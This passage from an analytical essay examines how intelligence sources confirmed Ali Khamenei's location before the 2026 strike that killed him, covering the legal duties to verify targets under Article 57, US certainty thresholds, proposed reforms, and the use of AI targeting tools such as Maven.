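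This makes the officers' judgements independent, but they may still rely on the same evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army considers 100 strikes in which the target is absent. In 60 of them the file would mislead any careful officer, perhaps because the target's guards are at the house without him. In the other 40 the file contains a clue to his absence that each officer has a one in five chance of missing.

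One officer would approve 68 of the 100 strikes. Two officers reading the same file separately would both approve about 62, because the second officer catches carelessness. If the army instead required approval from one officer and an independent human source who wrongly says yes 15 percent of the time, only about 10 strikes would go ahead, because the source can also catch a misleading file.

The rule would have been a much stronger check if one officer had worked only from Israel's cameras and phone data and the other only from the CIA's human source. No public account indicates whether they divided the evidence this way. Because the source was the CIA's, Israeli officers probably had to rely on the agency's description of what the source knew. People briefed on the intelligence called it "high fidelity", which is much vaguer than even a source rating.

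It is unclear how widely the army applies the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the hasty checks in Gaza that officers described. The rule may cover only senior targets, or the army may not have followed it in Gaza. The officers could also have left a later check out of their accounts.

### Who takes the credit

| Account | Who provided it | What it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | People briefed on the operation | Months of CIA tracking, and CIA knowledge of the morning meeting |
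| CBS News | One person familiar with the matter | The same |
| Landay and colleagues | American sources | Israeli detection of the morning meeting |
| The Irish Times | Israeli officials and people familiar with the operation | Israeli cameras and phone data, plus a CIA human source |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Mainly Israeli security officials | A year of watching the group, and Israeli knowledge of the new time |
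| NPR | A senior Israeli defence official | Hacked traffic cameras |

Of these accounts, only the Financial Times article in The Irish Times mentions a CIA human source, and it relies on two unnamed people. The others neither confirm nor contradict this, since "the CIA learned" could refer to a spy, an intercept or both.

The Israeli officials who spoke to the Washington Post disputed that there was a single breakthrough. They said Israel had been monitoring the Group of Five for much of the past year, and that the group met almost every week, sometimes in different places. This is compatible with the American version, since Israel could have known the group's habits while the CIA's source supplied details of that week's meeting. Similarly, a source in Caracas reportedly identified which of several houses Maduro was using.

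A year of weekly meetings would also have given Israel dozens of chances to compare its forecasts with what happened. No official has released any record of such comparisons, which would be the best evidence of how reliable the system was.

Both governments had reasons to shape accounts of the strike. According to CBS News, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a congressman that the United States "did not target Khamenei". Stressing the CIA's role let American officials claim some of the success while attributing the killing to Israel. Trump was less careful to make that distinction, and Airwars records claims of responsibility from both countries. IBTimes India (2026) reports that the Israeli military credited its own intelligence directorate with finding two gatherings of senior officials.

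A former French officer told Bar that the details of covert operations are "a major communications battleground". In June, for example, Trump suggested that satellites could read the name on a person's badge, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *‘Thought They’d Never Be Caught’* (2026). No known satellite can do anything close to that.

The public accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the source, including who the person was and how close they were to Khamenei. "Human source" could mean a bodyguard who saw him every morning or a clerk who had read the agenda for a meeting. It is also unknown whether the source saw Khamenei on the day of the strike, or whether the CIA asked a leading question.

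### Who was in the compound

The strike killed Khamenei, but he may not have been in the meeting. According to Barnes and colleagues, the senior security officials were in one building and he was in another nearby. Israeli officials told the Washington Post that he was with family on an above-ground floor of his residence. Two Iranian sources told Landay and colleagues that he had met two advisers at a secure location shortly before the strikes. He may have just left a meeting or been about to join one.

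If the source said that Khamenei would be in the room with his generals at 9:40, that was probably wrong. The error would not have saved him, because Israeli jets fired as many as 30 munitions at the complex. An attack of that size can succeed with a less exact location than the Doha attack needed, but it kills more of the people nearby.

Israel was right about several of the others it expected to be present. The dead included Revolutionary Guards commander Mohammad Pakpour, defence minister Aziz Nasirzadeh and senior adviser Ali Shamkhani. State television reported that they and the armed forces' chief of staff, Abdolrahim Mousavi, had died "during a Defence Council meeting", according to AFP's *Iran’s top generals wiped out* (2026).

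Majid Mousavi, who was also on the list of those expected, was alive three weeks later. He had succeeded Hajizadeh as head of the aerospace force, and Iran International's *IRGC aerospace chief faces internal criticism over battlefield absence* (2026) reports that senior Guards officials complained that he was not with his troops. He may have skipped the meeting, or attended and survived.

Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, also survived the day. He was one of the two advisers who had reportedly just met Khamenei. Later in the war, Israel announced that it had killed Larijani in another strike, according to PBS News.

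The most important survivor was Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who became supreme leader in March. Israeli officials said he was badly injured but lived partly because he had gone into the garden. The leaked audio also indicates that he was outside shortly before the missiles hit. Even a source who saw him go out could hardly have reported it in time, since the missiles may already have been in the air. It isn't clear whether Israel was trying to kill Mojtaba.

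His wife, Zahra Haddad-Adel, died in the attack. Asharq Al-Awsat also lists Khamenei's daughter, son-in-law and infant granddaughter among the dead. Bar's early report includes Khamenei's wife, but the later article does not. Other people at the compound reportedly held administrative jobs, and Airwars counts them as civilians.

The two-officer rule requires the army to establish who is with the target, so the officers should have considered the family. Khamenei was at home, where relatives were likely to be too. Either the planners expected to kill them and accepted it, or they did not know who was in the house. No official has said which of these is true, or what limit the planners set on civilian deaths.

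### What the killing achieved

The strikes killed about 40 Iranian officials, according to an estimate in RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026). RUSI describes intelligence as the foundation of this short-term success, but argues that it had little influence on the decision to go to war. Weeks earlier, the CIA had assessed that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei, but it presented this as only one possibility.

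After a month of war, senior Israeli officials told the Washington Post that the regime was battered but stable, and that it felt triumphant. More militant subordinates had often replaced the men Israel killed. Ariel Levite, an expert on Israeli security, said Israel had turned assassination from an occasional necessity into a strategy.

The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman makes a similar criticism in Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence* (2026). He thinks tactical intelligence worked exactly as it should in the killing of Khamenei, but that Israel keeps failing to turn such successes into lasting results.

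David Barnea, who led the Mossad until June 2026, was more hopeful. According to The Jerusalem Post's *David Barnea shares Mossad role in Nasrallah assassination, Iran war details*, he believed the regime would fall within a year if Trump kept up the pressure, and had never promised it would fall at once. That year is not over, but by mid-November the war was still unresolved and ships were still being attacked in the Strait of Hormuz.

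The doubts about strategy don't show that the intelligence about 28 February was poor. A source who knows where a leader will be on a given morning may have no idea who would replace him, so confirming the leader's location doesn't support a guess about his successor.

### Arrests and executions

Iran responded to each wave of killings by trying to remove the devices and people that had exposed its leaders. After the June attacks began, it extended its phone ban to bodyguards, who were supposed to carry only walkie-talkies. Team leaders could keep phones if they did not travel with the officials. Iranian officials concluded that someone had broken the new rule at the bunker meeting on 16 June.

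Iran also hunted for spies. Iranian officials told the New York Times in August 2025 that the authorities had quietly detained dozens of people from the military, the intelligence services and the government, some of them high-ranking. That month Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, whom it accused of spying for Israel and helping Israel kill another scientist.

The executions continued after Khamenei's death. On 3 August 2026, RFE/RL's *Iran Hangs Two It Claims 'Spied' For Israel As Execution Surge Continues* reported the hanging of two more men and a surge in executions since the war began.

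Outsiders cannot verify whether the people detained in 2025 were spies. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied links to them. It could not easily clear an innocent person, because each denial would help Iran narrow its search for the real agents. Iranian security officials had failed to protect their leaders, so they had reason to produce culprits.

Ahmad Vahidi, a senior general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said after the June war that the enemy got most of its intelligence from satellites, electronic data and other technology. If he was right, investigators may have blamed people for leaks that came from a guard's phone or a traffic camera. But he may have preferred to blame technology because it was less embarrassing than admitting there were traitors.

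The danger could make future confirmation worse even if few real agents are caught. A frightened source contacts the handler less often, so reports are older when they arrive. People with the best access have the most to fear, because few others could have known what they report. But Israeli officials told ProPublica that the regime's unpopularity had made recruitment much easier. Some recruits wanted revenge for torture, while others wanted medical care for a relative, and the executions may lead more people to want revenge.

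### A successor without a phone

In August, Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) relayed a London Times report that Mojtaba Khamenei had apparently not used a phone or a computer for more than 150 days. Israel and the United States therefore had to rely on human sources to look for him. According to the report, his face is disfigured and he lives in an underground bunker, which he is afraid to leave in daylight in case a satellite identifies him.

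Some people in the intelligence services thought he had died on 28 February or soon afterwards and that the Revolutionary Guards were lying about it. But in June, Mossad sources had told The Jerusalem Post that he was truly in control, and Israeli military intelligence had reportedly held that view since at least mid-April.

Informants can't easily settle this question. If the Guards were hiding Khamenei's death, they would have told most officials that he was alive, and an honest source would repeat this. The source would say the same thing if Khamenei was alive, so the report would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.

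Rami Igra, a former Mossad official, suggested that Mojtaba might communicate through paper notes passed along several layers of couriers. A courier near the end of such a chain could report where the notes went, which might lead an intelligence service to a bunker. But he would not know who had written the replies unless he had seen Mojtaba. With no phone to track and no camera underground, the service would have little way to check his report before acting.

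## What law and military rules require before a strike

The main international rule, Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the target is not a military objective, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No treaty specifies how many sources must agree before an attack.

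### What "feasible" means

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes verification as a duty of diligence, not of result. A commander who checks carefully and is still deceived has not necessarily broken the rule. But the attacker must use the most effective means reasonably available, and anyone in doubt must get more information before attacking. If time passes between the decision and the attack, the attacker must also update the information.

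A later weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations, which allows for haste. According to Human Rights Watch, Major General Stanley McChrystal said in 2003 that fleeting targets in Iraq still received a legal review, but "at a much accelerated process". Quéguiner accepts such shortcuts if they still allow real precautions.

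Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for checking less. This is an interpretation of the rule, not settled law, but it is persuasive because otherwise an army could reduce its duty to check each target by adding more targets to its list.

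The duty continues after an attack begins. On 14 April 1999, NATO attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times before its planners began to doubt that the convoy was military. They stopped for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attack when they learned that there were civilian vehicles among the military ones. Quéguiner thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but could still be liable for not doubting the target before the first bombs fell.

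According to Quéguiner, an intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information, and a commander is responsible for misusing reliable information through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Defenders may lawfully use decoys unless the decoys lead the attacker to mistake civilians for a military target and hit them. For this reason, some lawyers think that Britain's wartime use of double agents to steer German bombs would be illegal today.

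### Who has to follow the rule

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Article 57 therefore did not bind the United States or Israel as a treaty obligation when they killed Ali Khamenei. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the protocol.

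Marchant's doctoral thesis on intelligence standards in targeting, *Know Your Enemy* (2019), finds good support for the general principle that parties to a conflict must take feasible precautions, which the Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* also states. The details are less certain. The United States maintains that a state can exempt itself from a new customary rule by persistently objecting to it, and critics say the International Committee of the Red Cross, in identifying customary rules, relied too much on governments' statements and too little on their conduct.

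Israel's Supreme Court set out a fairly demanding version of the duty to check in a 2006 ruling on targeted killings. It said that before attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, the army needs thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, and that an independent investigation must follow the attack. The United States and Israel therefore both accept a duty to check, but have more freedom than the treaty's members to dispute what that duty includes.

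If doubt remains about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A similar presumption applies to houses, schools and other places that normally have a civilian use. When Britain joined, it declared that the presumption about people applies only when the doubt is substantial. These presumptions did not protect the school in Minab. The military database listed the site as a military facility. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, even though those warnings gave them a reason for doubt.

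### One source or three

The law requires attackers to do what they reasonably can to check a target. The quality of the reports matters more than their number, so one good report may be enough. Quéguiner wrote that using informants to check phone positions in Iraq might have met this standard if the informants had been reliable.

Suppose two armies each have a prediction that there is a 70 percent chance an enemy commander is in a certain house. One army has an inside source who can safely answer within an hour, and the other has nobody to ask. An attack by either army would put the family next door in the same danger, but the first army would probably break the rule if it attacked without asking its source. The second might comply if it had used every means it had and its commander was convinced that the target was there.

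The rule also requires more of an army with a good network of informants, because more checks are feasible. It can still decide not to contact a source for fear of exposing him, since military considerations count in judging what is feasible. Outsiders could rarely tell whether that was the real reason.

Marchant argues that better surveillance technology has tightened the standard in practice over the past two decades, but concedes that the position is far from clear. An army with a drone overhead can hardly claim it had no way to look. But a drone would not have revealed the name of the man in the car in Takhar, so better technology does not remove the need for a human source.

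### The American thresholds

The United States has added its own standards. The strictest applied only outside what it calls "areas of active hostilities", roughly its recognised war zones, and presidents have repeatedly changed them.

| Rule | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential guidance, 2013 | Near certainty that the target is present and that no civilians will be harmed | Outside areas of active hostilities |
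| Trump's rules, 2017 | Reportedly, reasonable certainty that the target is present; near certainty about civilians, with exceptions | Outside areas of active hostilities |
| Biden's memorandum, 2022 | Near certainty on both points again | Outside areas of active hostilities, with an exception for self-defence |
| Trump's changes, 2025 | More authority for commanders; no published standard of certainty | Outside areas of active hostilities |
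| *Law of War Manual*, 2023 change | Presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective | All armed conflicts |
| Positive identification | Reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target | Wherever the rules of engagement require it, including war zones |

Officials in the Biden administration reportedly found that, under exceptions to the 2017 rules, the plans for some countries kept the requirement of near certainty that women and children would not be harmed but accepted reasonable certainty for adult men. Press reports in February 2025 said that President Trump had lifted the Biden limits on strikes and raids outside war zones. The public record does not show what level of certainty, if any, replaced them.

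The 2023 change to the manual reversed an earlier edition's position that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status. It brought the American position closer to the protocol, and it applies to far more strikes than the presidential rules did because it covers every armed conflict. But it sets no standard for how strong the contrary information must be.

None of the published standards gives a percentage. One officer might take near certainty to mean 95 percent and reasonable certainty to mean 80 percent. The driver's new confirmation raises the chance to 93 percent, which would meet that officer's threshold for reasonable certainty but not for near certainty. Another officer might set near certainty at 90 percent and approve the same strike. The captains in Samet's study disagreed by more than five percentage points over a single source rating.

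In the Joint Chiefs' instruction on collateral damage, positive identification concerns whether the object of attack is a legitimate military target, not whether it is the particular man the planners have in mind. Quéguiner thinks an attack aimed at a specific individual requires more, namely definite knowledge of the person's name and function. Joint doctrine on air defence also uses the term for identification by sight, sensors or friend-or-foe signals. The driver's word could help to meet the Joint Chiefs' definition but hardly the air-defence one.

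Joint targeting doctrine also separates vetting from validation. Vetting assesses the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, while validation checks that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A lawyer could therefore do the validation correctly and still approve a strike on the wrong house, because someone else was responsible for checking the intelligence.

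### What a reviewer cannot see

Suppose the lawyer reviewing a strike has a one-paragraph report from the driver, graded B2. The service has left out the driver's name, his job and what it pays him, because anyone who learns them could leak them. The lawyer therefore cannot tell whether the driver sees the target every day, or whether he wants the target dead over a debt. If a second B2 report contains the same claim, it may come from the cook, who heard it from the driver, and the lawyer cannot check whether the two reports are independent.

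A software score can be hard to question. Human Rights Watch points out that the model's reasoning may be unreadable, that the user may not know what data it used, and that a company or government may keep the details secret. The user then has to apply the law using information he cannot test. Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* adds that a misleadingly high confidence score can anchor a commander's judgement, so that later doubts change it too little.

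The two problems need different remedies. The handler knows the driver's identity and, without naming him, could tell the lawyer whether any of his earlier reports went into the software's data. Perhaps nobody can explain why the software arrived at 70 percent, but technicians can run it on a thousand past days and count how often it was right, which they cannot do with the driver. In a joint operation the handler may be unreachable, as the CIA handler probably was for the Israeli officers who had to confirm Khamenei's location under the two-officer rule.

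People outside the military see even less. Marchant found that every state keeps its targeting procedures secret. Of the three countries she compared, Britain was the most secretive, Germany had to defend some of its strikes in court, and the United States released investigations with parts blacked out. Customary law develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires, so secrecy also makes it harder for a clearer rule to emerge.

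### Ways to make the check stronger

The easiest improvement would be to record the prediction before anyone asks the source. The software could save the place, time and probability, and the handler could write down the exact question. Nobody could then change "the east building at nine" to "somewhere in the compound that morning" and count the driver's answer as a match.

Some predictions change every minute, so staff would have to save the version that prompted the question. Otherwise, they could pick whichever version fitted the answer. Officers who fear an inquiry might make their predictions vague, and the record does not prevent leading questions. Even so, this reform takes so little effort that it is hard to see a good reason against it.

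Tracing every report to its origin would do more to prevent circular reporting, but it is more dangerous because an enemy who stole the register of sources could arrest everyone on it. A service could instead give each original observer a code number. The lawyer reviewing a strike could then see that three reports came from the same observer without learning who it was. This would fail if a source passed on news without saying that she had heard it from someone else. Partner services would also have to use the same numbers, which could reveal to them that they were running the same person.

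The Kabul strike is the best argument for assigning a reviewer to argue against the target. In an invented example, 10 of 100 proposed strikes are mistakes, and the reviewer stops 4 of these but also 9 of the 90 sound ones. About 7 percent of the strikes that go ahead are then mistakes, instead of 10 percent. For attacks on family homes, this improvement is surely worth losing some sound strikes, but a commander trying to destroy a missile launcher before it fires might reasonably decide that it isn't.

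A bigger worry is that colleagues learn to ignore someone whose job is to object. A reviewer who only rereads the same file will also miss any error that the file doesn't show. The reviewer would be much more useful with the power to order one more check, such as asking the driver an open question or watching the car for a few more minutes.

The duty to update old information implies a time limit on confirmations. In the earlier example, where half of the man's plans change within six hours, the chance stays above 90 percent for only about 70 minutes after the driver confirms, but above 80 percent for about seven hours. The right limit therefore depends on both the threshold and the kind of fact.

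A deadline can make people rush. A commander whose confirmation expires at 10:00 may strike at 9:55 instead of waiting for a better view, and a handler who has to renew the confirmation may contact the driver more often than is safe. Expiry should therefore reduce the weight given to a report without automatically requiring anyone to ask again.

Publishing error rates after strikes would show whether these measures worked. But militaries first have to find out whom they hit, which they did badly in Iraq and reportedly stopped doing for junior suspects in Gaza. To publish separate error rates for strikes that used AI, they would also have to record which ones did.

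Error rates are also hard to judge from a small number of strikes. Even if strikes hit the wrong person 14 percent of the time, a run of 20 without a mistake would still happen about one time in 20. Governments can also fairly object to publishing details that could expose a source. Yearly totals, released after a delay and divided by the type of evidence behind the strike, would reduce that risk. The totals should include strikes that a check prevented, or a cautious unit will look merely inactive.

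### The 2022 plan, Congress and the UN

The Pentagon had begun to adopt one of these ideas. In August 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for new specialist staff, a centre for civilian protection, and "red teams" to challenge assumptions that could lead to the wrong target. Congress wrote the centre into law, which makes it harder to abolish but does not guarantee it any staff. The Pentagon has since cut most of its civilian-harm workforce, leaving much of the plan largely unimplemented.

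In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon to store reports of failures and near misses. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and gave important testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

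Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares this year's Senate bills. Elissa Slotkin's would require evidence that AI systems used in decisions about force make no more errors than trained human operators. Kirsten Gillibrand's would require a person to further review uncertain outputs, and Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.

Slotkin's is the easiest of these to measure, but the result would depend on the test. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that current tests of AI models reveal little about how the models perform when their users are under time pressure and in a military hierarchy. A system could recognise vehicles better than an analyst and still lead a tired officer to approve a strike on the wrong one.

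Just Security notes that the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence a human reviewer needs. None of the provisions it describes would require a human source to be independent of the software. The record-keeping rule would help if the records showed which informants' reports the software had used. The final wording will determine whether that rule covers a system such as Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire at them.

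Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from its own draft and the bill the House passed in July. The committee's announcement does not mention AI.

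A United Nations resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, which cannot oblige any state to change its practice. Human Rights Watch used them to call for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards such as meaningful human control and traceable outputs. The phrase "basis for targeting decisions" seems to allow software that is used to question targets. Banning that software too could do harm, because it might detect that an old military site now has a playground.

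### Whether AI leaves more time to check

Military leaders argue that AI improves the check. Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs US Central Command, says in a recording broadcast by Democracy Now! that people will always make the final decision, and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Joseph Votel, who held the same post until 2019, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that reads everything could find an overlooked note that would prevent a strike on a school.

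The time software saves can be used to check each target for longer or to process more targets. Suppose a team has 60 working hours a day, and each target needs five hours of data gathering and one hour of checking. The team can finish ten targets a day. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the team can check ten targets for almost six hours each, or keep the one-hour check and finish 55.

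In Iran, the command appears to have used much of the time AI saved to strike more targets. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or one target every 173 seconds. Just Security reports that the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what the military could process before Maven. Commanders had good reason to move quickly, since a launcher destroyed on the first day cannot fire on the second. That reason is much weaker for a fixed building that has been on file for years, where the delay from a minimum review time would do little harm.
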